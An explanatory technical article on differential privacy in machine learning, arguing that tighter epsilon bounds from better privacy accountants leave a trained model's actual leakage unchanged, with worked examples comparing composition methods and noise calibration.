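# Why tighter differential-privacy upper bounds do not reduce the actual privacy loss of a trained model

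## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and the privacy bound

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one record in the data behind it. Computer scientists formally defined it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft have since adopted it. In machine learning, the computation is model training. A developer training a model on hospital notes, for example, adds random noise during training and can then publish a number, ε (epsilon), that limits how much the training can reveal about any single note. Smaller values mean stronger protection, but at zero the model would learn nothing from the notes.

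The published ε is calculated, and it is usually an upper bound because the exact value cannot be computed in practice. Over the past decade, researchers have found ways to calculate tighter bounds, which give a lower ε for the same training run, sometimes several times lower.

### The definition

A *mechanism* is a randomised procedure, with all its settings fixed, that turns a dataset into an output, such as an average, a table or the weights of a neural network. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. Running the mechanism on each of them gives two probability distributions over outputs. The *privacy loss* for a particular output is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is under one dataset than under the other.

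Suppose a mechanism answers "yes" or "no" to whether Alice's record is in the dataset, giving the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. This is a version of randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. *SoK* (Desfontaines and Pejó, 2019), a survey of privacy definitions, counts randomised response as the first differentially private mechanism. The probability of "yes" is 75% if Alice's record is in the dataset and 25% if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so the privacy loss at "yes" is ln 3, or about 1.1. At "no" it is about −1.1. Removing Bob's record instead doesn't change the distribution of answers, so the privacy loss is zero.

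A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition must hold for every pair, so the worst pair determines the smallest ε that works. For the mechanism above, that ε is 1.1, and it is due to Alice alone, even though Bob has perfect protection under the same ε. The mechanism also satisfies the condition with any larger ε, such as 2 or 10, because an inequality that holds with a factor of 3 on the right also holds with any larger factor.

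Because ε is an exponent, it is easy to underestimate how much privacy loss a given value allows. Randomised response gives the true answer about 73% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 8, as *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out, it does so about 99.97% of the time, which is almost no protection.

Training usually relies on Gaussian noise, and for that the definition needs some slack. Far out in the tails of a bell curve there are outputs so lopsided that no finite ε covers them, although they almost never occur. The remedy is a second parameter, δ (delta). A mechanism satisfies *(ε, δ)-differential privacy* if

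Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all the same pairs and sets. δ has to be tiny. A mechanism that publishes one complete record, picked at random from n, passes with δ = 1/n, as Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, note, and it exposes somebody every time. Hence the usual advice, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, repeat in their guide for practitioners: keep δ well below 1/n.

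A larger δ permits a smaller ε. Allowing the Alice mechanism a δ of 0.05 lowers its ε from 1.10 to 1.03 (the logarithm of 0.70/0.25), so an ε is incomplete without its δ. The guarantee also depends on the definition of "neighbouring". Some authors let neighbours differ by swapping one record for another instead of adding or removing one. A swap can shift a sum twice as far, and Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the same ε is then roughly twice as strong a guarantee.

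### What epsilon means for an attacker

A *membership inference attack* tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. The attacker looks at the output and guesses "in" or "out". Two rates describe how good the guesses are. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker guesses "in" when the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker guesses "in" when it was not.

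Differential privacy limits these rates directly. Let S be the set of outputs at which the attacker guesses "in". The probability of landing in S with Alice's record present is the TPR, and without it the FPR, so the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

In the example above, an attacker who believes the answer has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%, which is exactly what the limit allows. Applying the definition to the "out" guesses gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR − δ), and the lower of the two applies. In the example, the second limit is lower at any FPR above 25%.

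Attacks do real harm at low false positive rates, because an attacker who labels half the population as members of the training set has learned little about Alice. At an FPR of 1% and a negligible δ, ε = 1 limits the TPR to 2.7%. With ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, and the two inequalities together allow a TPR of 99.995%. An ε of 10 becomes restrictive only at much lower false positive rates, such as one in 100,000, where it caps the TPR at 22%.

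An attacker can trade false positives against false negatives, so one pair of rates does not fully describe a mechanism. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses the whole *trade-off curve*, which gives the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any attack can reach at each false positive rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best attack for a given pair of datasets guesses "in" whenever the privacy loss of the observed output is above some threshold, and moving the threshold traces out the curve. If the output carries no information, the curve is the straight line on which the two error rates add up to 100%. The further the curve falls below that line, the easier the attack is.

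A single (ε, δ) pair replaces the curve with a few straight segments underneath it, and the fit can be poor. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside machine learning. The US Census Bureau's published figure for its 2020 redistricting data was ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which allows an attacker a TPR of nearly 100% at a 1% FPR. The Bureau had derived that figure from a guarantee in another form. Terada and colleagues found that, at a 1% FPR, the original guarantee is as strict as a plain ε of about 4.25, which caps the TPR at around 70%.

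### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records and computes each record's gradient, a vector that shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that record. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction of the average gradient. One unusual record with a very large gradient can change the weights a lot, and an attacker looks for that effect.

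DP-SGD, the differentially private version, limits the pull and then hides it. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it for deep networks, one step goes like this:

1. Go through the dataset and include each record in the batch with probability q, independently of all the others. This is *Poisson subsampling*. With 60,000 records and q = 0.01, a batch holds about 600 records, though the exact number varies from step to step.
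2. Compute each record's gradient separately and clip it to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The factor σ (sigma) is the *noise multiplier*.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

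After clipping, the presence or absence of one record can move the sum by at most C, whatever the record contains, and the noise has a spread of σ times that. The random batches help further. In most steps Alice's record is absent and has no direct influence, and the attacker does not know which steps those are. When a step's own ε is small, subsampling shrinks it by roughly the factor q. (Many training pipelines shuffle the data and cut it into batches instead, and this result does not carry over to them as it stands.)

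The guarantee for a complete run then depends on q, σ, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. It does not depend on C, because the noise grows in proportion to C. The standard calculation also does not use the learning rate, the architecture or the records themselves, so anyone who has the four numbers can compute the bound without seeing the model. In the range covered by Abadi and colleagues' main theorem, ε grows in proportion to q√(T log(1/δ))/σ, so doubling the noise multiplier σ halves ε, and running four times as many steps doubles it.

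Noise reduces accuracy, which is why published values of ε are often uncomfortably large. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best accuracy at ε ≈ 1 was only 60%, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

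### Adding up the steps

Each step reveals a little about the training data, and training can take many thousands of steps. A *privacy accountant* is a calculation that takes the settings of a training run and returns an upper bound on ε for the whole run.

Accountants can do this because privacy losses add. The probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of the probabilities at each step, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The simplest way to bound the sum is to assume the worst at every step, so that k steps at ε each give a total of kε. This bound is correct but usually far too high, as a weaker version of the Alice mechanism shows. If the mechanism gives the true answer with probability 0.505, the privacy loss of one answer is +0.02 or −0.02. Over 10,000 answers, the worst possible total is 200, but reaching it would take 10,000 true answers in a row. With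 Alice present, the total averages about 2 with a standard deviation of about 2, and it exceeds 10 around three times in 100,000. So the repeated mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 200 and δ = 0, and also with ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001. Most of the difference between a high bound and a low one comes from how closely the accountant follows the distribution of the total rather than assuming the worst case.

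Standard accounting for DP-SGD also assumes a strong attacker, who sees the model after every step and not just at the end. The resulting bound covers anything the attacker later computes from those models, because processing an output without further access to the data cannot raise ε.

### A property of the procedure

Older privacy standards applied to the released data. For example, k-anonymity requires every combination of identifying fields in a table to occur at least k times, which anyone can check from the table itself. Differential privacy, as Desfontaines and Pejó put it, makes anonymity a property of the process instead. A file of weights therefore has no ε. It is one draw from a distribution, and the same file could have come from a run with Alice's record or, with a somewhat different probability, from a run without it. Two training runs on the same data with the same settings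 produce different files under the same ε, even if one file happens to reveal more about Alice than the other.

"The privacy loss of a trained model" can mean three things. It may mean the *reported bound*, which is the ε that an accountant returns for a given δ. It may mean the *exact worst-case epsilon*, which is the smallest ε that holds for the mechanism at that δ, over all neighbouring datasets and all tests. Modi and colleagues call this the "true privacy" parameter, and it is usually unknown for a real training run. It may also mean *leakage*, which is what an observer can infer about a record from the output, given the actual data and the observer's access. Leakage can be far lower than the worst case, as it was for Bob. *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models* (2023) proposes measuring privacy for a specific model and dataset because the maximum that ε bounds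 depends on the worst possible pair of datasets.

Suppose that a hospital trained a model last year and published an ε of 10, and that a better accountant now gives an ε of 1 for the same settings and the same δ. For an attacker with a 1% false positive rate, the cap on the true positive rate falls from 99.995% to under 3%. The model's weights have not changed, however, so no patient is better protected than before. Abadi and colleagues reported a gap nearly this wide in 2016. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem of the time gave an ε of 9.34, and their own accountant gave 1.26.

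## Why re-analysis cannot change what a model leaks

Re-analysis lowered the ε of the hospital's model from 10 to 1 but made no attack on the model harder. The proof takes four steps. Let D be the training data with Alice's record and D′ the same data without it.

1. The training settings and the data determine how likely every possible output is. Call the resulting distributions P (for D) and P′ (for D′).
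2. An attack is a rule φ that gives, for each output x, the probability φ(x) that the attacker guesses "in". Its true positive rate is the average of φ(x) when x comes from P. Its false positive rate is the average when x comes from P′.
3. An accountant takes the training settings and a δ and returns a number. The training program does not use that number.
4. Replacing one accountant with another therefore leaves P, P′ and φ as they were, so both rates stay the same.

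This holds for every rule φ, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the whole trade-off curve doesn't change. The attacker's background knowledge and computing power only affect which φ the attacker can use, so the argument holds regardless of them. It also covers attacks with other aims, such as reconstructing Alice's record, because the chance of success is again an average over P. Publishing the new ε doesn't help an attacker, since the accountant returns the same number for the same settings whether or not Alice's record is in the dataset. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *That which we call private*, after other researchers' attack results had seemed to contradict it.

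### The exact worst-case epsilon

Two accountants that return 10 and 1 for the same run and the same δ are putting bounds on one definite quantity. Modi and colleagues write it as

ε\*(δ) = log sup_{D, D′} sup_E (Pr[M(D) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ E].

This is the definition of differential privacy, rearranged to isolate ε. "Sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. D and D′ range over all neighbouring datasets, and E ranges over all sets of outputs, which amounts to trying every possible test. The right-hand side does not depend on the accountant used to bound ε.

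Trying fewer datasets and fewer tests can only give a smaller value. That is how an *audit* works: the auditor plants a record, trains many models with and without it, and converts the success of an attack into a lower bound on ε. This gives the chain

audited lower bound ≤ exact worst-case ε ≤ reported bound.

The second inequality is a theorem, if the accountant's proof and code are correct. The first holds only with some statistical confidence, because the auditor has a limited number of trained models. Modi and colleagues warn that common shortcuts, such as choosing the best test and scoring it on the same models, can inflate the "lower bound" above the actual privacy loss. Better accountants lower the upper bound and better attacks raise the lower bound, but neither changes the model's actual privacy loss.

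For a simple enough release, the exact value is computable. Suppose that the hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease, after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 5. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that such a release satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

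Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The older textbook formula, ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ, gives a higher value for two reasons. It approximates the tail of the bell curve, and it rests on a stricter requirement than differential privacy imposes, namely that the privacy loss reaches ε with probability at most δ. Removing these two sources of slack one at a time gives three bounds for the same noisy count, here at δ = 10⁻⁵:

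| Calculation | ε | TPR that this ε allows at 10% FPR | TPR of the best attack at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0.97 | 26% | 14% |
| Exact tail, stricter requirement | 0.87 | 24% | 14% |
| Exact condition | 0.73 | 21% | 14% |

The last column is computed directly from the two distributions, which are bell curves one unit apart. The best attack is to guess "in" whenever the published number is above a threshold. Even the bound from the exact ε is higher than the rate any attacker can reach, because a single (ε, δ) pair only coarsely summarizes the trade-off curve.

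Balle and Wang could find the exact value because the worst pair of datasets is easy to identify. It is any pair whose true counts are as far apart as possible. Training is harder to analyse because each gradient depends on weights that already contain noise from earlier steps. Accountants handle this by using a *dominating pair*, two simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as any two the mechanism can produce. The resulting bound is exact only if the mechanism's outputs on some real pair of datasets are equally easy to tell apart.

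For DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling and an observer who sees every step, the best upper bounds probably can't be tightened much further. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) treats the bounds from the best numerical accountants as exact in this setting, because audits with freely chosen datasets come close to matching them.

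The privacy bounds for other versions of DP-SGD can still be tightened. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, October 2026) showed this for batches of a fixed size and neighbouring datasets that differ by one swapped record. Lossless accountants track the full distribution of the privacy loss, and researchers generally expected them to give the lowest ε. But they need a dominating pair that is bad enough for every value of ε at once. Bok's accountant tracks one average of the privacy loss at a time (a Rényi divergence), so it can use a less extreme pair. It gives a smaller ε for some settings, though not all. Anyone who has already trained a model with one of those settings can now report a lower ε for it.

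### The privacy loss of one output

The exact worst-case ε covers every output the mechanism could produce. Once the hospital has published a particular number, the *realised privacy loss* is the privacy loss at that output.

Say that the true count is 100 with Alice and 99 without her, and that the published figure is 103.2. Both bell curves have some height at 103.2, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two heights is

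[(103.2 − 99)² − (103.2 − 100)²] / (2 · 5²) = (17.64 − 10.24) / 50 = 0.148.

In general, for an output o and true answers c and c′, the realised loss is

(c − c′)(2o − c − c′) / (2σ²).

Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, derive the same formula, except that they ignore the sign. The formula contains the two true answers, the output and the noise, but not ε or δ. So the loss is 0.148 whether the hospital reports an ε of 0.97 or 0.73. Someone who knew the rest of the data and initially thought Alice was equally likely to be in the dataset or not would, after seeing the output, put the probability that she is in it at 54%.

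A different draw of the noise would have given a different loss. If the published figure had been 92, the loss would have been −0.3, which is mild evidence that Alice is absent. When Alice is in the data, the loss is normally distributed with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.2 (by a lemma that Balle and Wang use), so it is usually far below all three bounds.

The loss can also be above them. It exceeds the exact ε of 0.73 in about two releases out of 10,000, which is about 20 times δ = 10⁻⁵. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, points out that people sometimes explain δ as the probability of a loss above ε, although that describes a different definition. In Sarwate and colleagues' formula for δ, an output with a loss L above ε has a weight of only 1 − e^(ε−L), so outputs with a loss just above ε add almost nothing to δ.

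Realised losses add up over several releases and partly cancel. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) gives an example of three queries, each of which can change an observer's odds by a factor of at most 1.5. Before the queries run, the simple bound on the combined factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. After the answers 1, 0 and 1, the actual factor is 1.5, because the second answer cancels one of the others.

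Publishing the realised loss instead of a bound can reveal the data, because the realised loss depends on them. Redberg and Wang show this with a noisy count. Suppose the hospital tells Alice that her loss was 0.148. She knows she is one of the patients in the count, so she can solve the formula for the total, which gives 100 or 107.4 (two answers, because Redberg and Wang's version drops the sign). Only 100 is a whole number, so she learns the exact total despite the noise. An accountant's bound depends only on the settings, so it is safe to publish.

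The noisy count now has four different numbers attached to it, any of which might pass for "the privacy loss":

| Quantity | Value for the noisy count | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bound | 0.97, 0.87 or 0.73 | Settings, δ, neighbouring relation, observer's access and choice of accountant |
| Exact worst-case ε | 0.73 | Settings, δ, neighbouring relation and observer's access |
| Leakage | At 10% FPR, a TPR of 14% for Alice and 10% for Bob | Settings, actual data, and the observer's access and knowledge |
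| Realised privacy loss | 0.148 for Alice, 0 for Bob | Settings, actual data and the published output |

Bob doesn't have the disease, so the count is the same with or without him, and an attacker can do no better than guess. The 14% for Alice assumes an observer who knows about all the other patients. An observer who knows less would do worse. The accountant affects only the first row.

### What has to stay fixed

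A fall in ε is due to the accountant alone only if both values are for the same mechanism, observer, neighbouring relation and δ.

Of these, δ is the easiest to overlook, because raising it lowers ε without changing the noise. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, which can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The neighbouring relation defines which pairs of datasets a privacy guarantee covers. Bok's figures are for datasets that differ by a swapped record, so they are not directly comparable with figures for datasets that differ by an added or removed record.

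Which tests an observer can run depends on what they can access. If the hospital keeps the intermediate models secret, outsiders have less information, and the exact worst-case ε may be lower. Any such protection comes from keeping the models secret and existed before anyone proved a bound for it.

Unlike re-analysis, changing the mechanism can change what the model leaks, because it changes the output. Suppose the hospital keeps ε = 0.97 but switches from the textbook formula to the exact condition. It can then reduce the noise from σ = 5 to about 3.8. The reported bound is still 0.97, but the best attack's TPR at a 10% FPR rises from 14.0% to 15.4%. A change to the mechanism can also lower leakage while the reported bound stays the same, which is what Modi and colleagues' method of filtering records during training aims to do.

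The premise in step 3, that training does not use the accountant's number, also fails when a run uses that number to determine whether to continue. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) studies a system that answers queries one at a time, adds up the realised losses and stops when the total gets too high. Its cautionary example is a mechanism that publishes the data outright with a tiny probability, at most δ, and otherwise publishes a blank.

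A blank answer adds nothing to the running total of privacy loss, so the total stays at zero. A naive stopping rule checks only that the next answer is unlikely to push the total over the limit, so it keeps allowing queries until one reveals the data, which is certain to happen eventually. Here the accountant is part of the mechanism, and replacing it would change what observers see. Taylor and colleagues' rule decides one step ahead, before the latest answer can influence the decision. They prove that the whole procedure, including stopping, is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

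### What a tighter bound is worth

A smaller ε leaves every attack as successful as before, but it does change what people know about the model, which is why researchers have spent a decade looking for smaller bounds. Gomez and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same DP-SGD run, which trained a large image-classification model. A single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ shows only that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate has a true positive rate of at most 99.95%. The full trade-off curve lowers that limit to 61%.

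The curve rules out an attack that identifies 80% of the members at that false positive rate, although the pair alone does not. That attack was impossible even before the curve was computed. Similarly, the hospital's original ε of 10 was not evidence that an attacker could identify 99.995% of its patients, only a bound too loose to rule out such an attack.

The proof is useful to an organisation that has to certify that its models meet a privacy limit, and to a regulator or patient who wants to know how bad an attack could get. For people whose records are in a model that is already public, a tighter bound shows that the risk they have already taken is smaller than the earlier bound allowed.

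Decisions based on the new number can still affect privacy. If the hospital releases only models with an ε of at most 1, the better accountant lets it publish a model it would have withheld, which exposes its patients to whatever that model leaks. If the hospital instead allows a total ε of 10 for everything it computes from the same records, the first model uses a tenth of that allowance under the new calculation rather than all of it. The hospital can then train more models on the same patients' records, and each may reveal a little more about them.

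## How different calculations bound the same training run

The main privacy accountants differ in how much of the privacy-loss distribution they keep at each step, and those that keep more usually give a lower ε. They all bound the success of the same attacker, who sees the model after every step and may know every record except Alice's, so the newer accountants' lower figures do not come from assuming a weaker attacker.

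To compare the calculations on a small run, suppose the hospital trains a model in 100 steps and uses all its records at every step, so q = 1. It clips each gradient to length 1, adds Gaussian noise with σ = 20 to their sum at each step, and wants a bound at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the whole run.

In the worst case, Alice's clipped gradient has length 1 at every step and points in a direction the attacker can predict. The attacker subtracts the other patients' gradients from each noisy sum, which leaves 100 numbers. Each has a standard deviation of 20, and a mean of 1 if Alice is in the data or 0 if she isn't. Their average has a standard deviation of 20/√100 = 2, so the whole run reveals as much about Alice as one noisy count with σ = 2. For a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker guesses "in" when the average exceeds 4.65. If Alice is in the data, this happens 3.4% of the time, and no other attack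 with the same false positive rate does better.

The same figure follows from the Gaussian trade-off curve, which van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, write as

G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

Here a is the false positive rate, and μ is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. With μ = 0.5 and a = 1%, the false negative rate is 96.6%.

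In each step, the privacy loss with Alice present is normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) = 0.00125 and standard deviation 1/σ = 0.05. Losses add, so the total over 100 steps has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The accountant bounds the upper tail of that total.

### Basic composition

Basic composition assumes the worst at every step, so both parameters add up: k steps that each satisfy (ε₀, δ₀)-differential privacy together satisfy (kε₀, kδ₀)-differential privacy. For a total δ of 10⁻⁵, each of the 100 steps gets δ₀ = 10⁻⁷. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise then gives

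ε₀ = √(2 ln(1.25/10⁻⁷)) / 20 = 0.286,

and the bound for the run is 100 times that, or 28.6.

The bound is loose because it adds up 100 near-worst-case losses. A loss of 0.286 in one step is almost six standard deviations above the mean, and the rule counts that much at every step. The resulting total of 28.6 is 57 standard deviations above the mean of the actual total loss.

With δ = 0, no general rule is better. Steinke (2022) proves this in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* using Laplace noise, for which some outputs reach the maximum loss at every step. These outputs occur only if all k noise values are positive, which has a probability below one in 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Every later method uses δ to disregard them.

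### Advanced composition

Positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the spread of a sum of k independent losses grows like √k rather than k. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. In the form that Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give, k steps that each satisfy (ε₀, δ₀)-differential privacy together satisfy it with δ = kδ₀ + δ′ and

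ε = ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε₀(e^ε₀ − 1).

The square-root term accounts for the spread of the total privacy loss, and the other term accounts for its mean. If the hospital gives half of its δ to the steps and half to δ′, then δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, δ′ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and ε₀ is 0.292. The two terms are then 14.4 and 9.9, so ε is 24.3. Steinke's sharper version replaces the second term with kε₀²/2, which lowers ε to about 18.7.

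Both figures are still far too high because the theorem uses only the pair (ε₀, δ₀), which many different mechanisms satisfy. One of them resembles the Alice mechanism, with a privacy loss of either +0.292 or −0.292 at every step. Its loss has a standard deviation of about 0.29, compared with 0.05 for the Gaussian step. The theorem has to hold for both, so it allows for nearly six times the Gaussian step's actual spread.

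That factor of six is √(2 ln(1.25/δ₀)), and it comes from converting each Gaussian step into an (ε₀, δ₀) pair. The square-root term then contains a similar factor for the whole run, so a small δ increases the bound twice. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) uses this case, repeated answers with Gaussian noise, to show that advanced composition is not tight.

Choosing a different δ₀ doesn't solve the problem, because a Gaussian step satisfies infinitely many (ε₀, δ₀) pairs and, as Gopi and colleagues point out, any single choice gives a suboptimal result. A better theorem about pairs doesn't solve it either. Researchers have already found the best possible formula for k identical pairs. For pairs that differ, *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) shows that computing the exact answer is #P-complete, so nobody expects a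 fast general algorithm. Even the exact answer would still cover the worst mechanism that fits the pairs, not the Gaussian noise the hospital used.

### Concentrated and Rényi differential privacy

A privacy accountant can avoid loosening the bound twice by converting to an (ε, δ) pair only once, at the end of the run. Until then, it can summarize each step by the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ), where Z is the privacy loss of a random output and t is a positive number. A larger t gives more weight to rare outputs with large losses. When steps are independent, the average for the whole run is the product of the averages for the steps, so the logarithms add.

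Bun and Steinke's *zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP) has a single parameter, ρ. A mechanism satisfies it if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every positive t,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ),

where E means the average. Gaussian noise meets this condition with equality at every t, with ρ = 1/(2σ²), so adding up the steps introduces no slack. The hospital's run has ρ = 100 × 0.00125 = 0.125. The conversion at the end is

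ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.125 + 2√(0.125 × 11.51) = 2.52.

The bound on ε falls from 24.3 to 2.52, and the remaining slack comes from the conversion. The exact δ for a given ε is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)), where Z is the privacy loss. This function is zero for losses below ε and never exceeds 1. The conversion replaces it with e^(t(Z−ε)), which is positive for small losses and exceeds 1 for large ones. Steinke gives a tighter conversion that scales the exponential down until it touches the exact function at one value of Z. For this run, that lowers the bound on ε to 2.17. Some slack remains because the exponential is still larger than the exact function at every other value of Z.

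*Rényi differential privacy*, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, uses the same averages but bounds each of them separately. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = log E[e^((α−1)Z)] / (α − 1),

and a mechanism satisfies (α, ε_α)-Rényi differential privacy if D_α is at most ε_α for all neighbouring datasets. In these terms, zCDP requires D_α to be at most ρα at every order above 1. Training with random batches does not fit a single straight line of that kind well, so accountants keep a list of orders instead. At the end they convert each one and report the lowest ε.

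Abadi and colleagues had already done this in 2016 under the name *moments accountant*. Their program computed the averages for values of t up to 32. This limit can matter when the noise is very large. With δ = 10⁻⁵, their conversion cannot return an ε below ln(10⁵)/32, or 0.36, however little the run reveals. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) mentions that at very small values of ε, the older composition theorem can give a smaller upper bound than the moments accountant, and the limit on t is one way this can happen.

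### Keeping the whole distribution

The ε for the hospital's run can be calculated without approximation because the total privacy loss is normally distributed. Steinke proves that Balle and Wang's exact condition for a single noisy number also holds for a long list of such numbers, and applying it with σ = 2 gives ε = 1.99.

Most training runs have no such formula, but a computer can follow the distribution of the total numerically. The method has three steps:

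1. Divide the range of possible privacy losses into a fine grid and compute the probability of each grid value for a single training step.
2. Combine the distribution with itself once for every training step. This operation is called convolution, and the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm from signal processing, makes it quick.
3. For each ε, compute δ as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) over the final distribution.

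The remaining slack comes from rounding privacy losses to a grid. Rounding every loss up gives a valid upper bound on ε, and rounding every loss down gives a lower bound. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) reports the upper bound and uses the lower one to show how much of the reported ε is due to rounding.

In *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2020), Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues derived strict upper and lower bounds for training with random batches. Gopi and colleagues then made the method practical for long runs. Training runs commonly take between 1,000 and 300,000 steps, but in their tests the earlier program became unstable beyond 2,000. They shift the grid of privacy-loss values so that rounding leaves the mean privacy loss unchanged. Rounding errors from different steps then cancel, so a much coarser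 grid is accurate enough. For full-batch training, where an exact formula is available, the exact curve lay between their program's two bounds.

A lower ε is a better bound only if the calculation does not understate the privacy loss. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses the central limit theorem to approximate the total privacy loss with a normal distribution. The approximation improves as the number of steps grows, but it can err in either direction. For a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, Gopi and colleagues found that it significantly understated ε and so gave a false guarantee. They found that the Rényi accountant significantly overstated ε, which still gives a valid guarantee.

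Numerical accountants combine the steps without loss, apart from rounding, but they don't remove any slack in the dominating pair. So Bok's Rényi accountant could give a tighter bound for fixed-size batches, and its advantage generally grew with the number of steps. The numerical accountants gave tighter bounds at σ = 1 and in short runs, where ε was often below 1 whichever method Bok used.

*Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) improves the pair itself for training on networks of connected records. Its numerical upper bounds are substantially lower than earlier Rényi bounds and close to the lower bounds it derives for the same training, so they cannot be tightened much further.

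### Choosing the noise from a target ε

So far the noise has been fixed, and each method has produced a different ε. Developers usually start by choosing an ε, often because a policy requires it, and then use the accountant to find the least noise that meets it. In that case, the choice of accountant changes the mechanism itself, because it changes how much noise is added.

The table shows the 100-step run with the noise fixed at σ = 20 and with the noise set for ε = 2, using δ = 10⁻⁵ throughout. At σ = 20, the best attack has a true positive rate of 3.4% at a 1% false positive rate, whichever method the hospital uses to compute the bound. The last column gives the true positive rate at the same false positive rate after the hospital sets the noise for ε = 2.

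| Calculation | ε with σ = 20 | σ needed for ε = 2 | Best attack's TPR at that σ (1% FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 28.6 | 286 | 1.1% |
| Advanced composition | 24.3 | 155 | 1.2% |
| zCDP, simple conversion | 2.52 | 25.0 | 2.7% |
| zCDP, sharper conversion | 2.17 | 21.5 | 3.1% |
| Exact calculation | 1.99 | 19.9 | 3.4% |

A hospital that moves from basic composition to the exact calculation can use about a fourteenth of the noise and still publish ε = 2. At a 1% false positive rate, this reduction in noise raises the best attack's true positive rate from barely above the 1% achieved by blind guessing to more than 3%.

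Both models satisfy the hospital's promise of ε = 2, which allows a true positive rate of up to 7.4% at this false positive rate. Neither model comes near that limit. The noisier model gave patients extra protection that the hospital had not promised and probably did not know about. With less noise, patients lose that extra protection but get a more accurate model, whereas the model with σ = 286 might have been useless.

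Researchers often present better accounting as a way to use less noise or train longer under the same privacy bound. Koskela and colleagues report that, for the binomial mechanism, which adds whole-number noise, their accountant allows up to 75% less noise variance than earlier published bounds at equal privacy, halving the noise's standard deviation. Gopi and colleagues calculate that lowering the calculated ε from 2 to 1 can let a developer train for four times as many epochs (passes through the data) within the same limit. "Equal privacy" in such comparisons means an equal bound. The actual privacy loss goes up, because less noise or more training makes the two distributions easier to tell apart.

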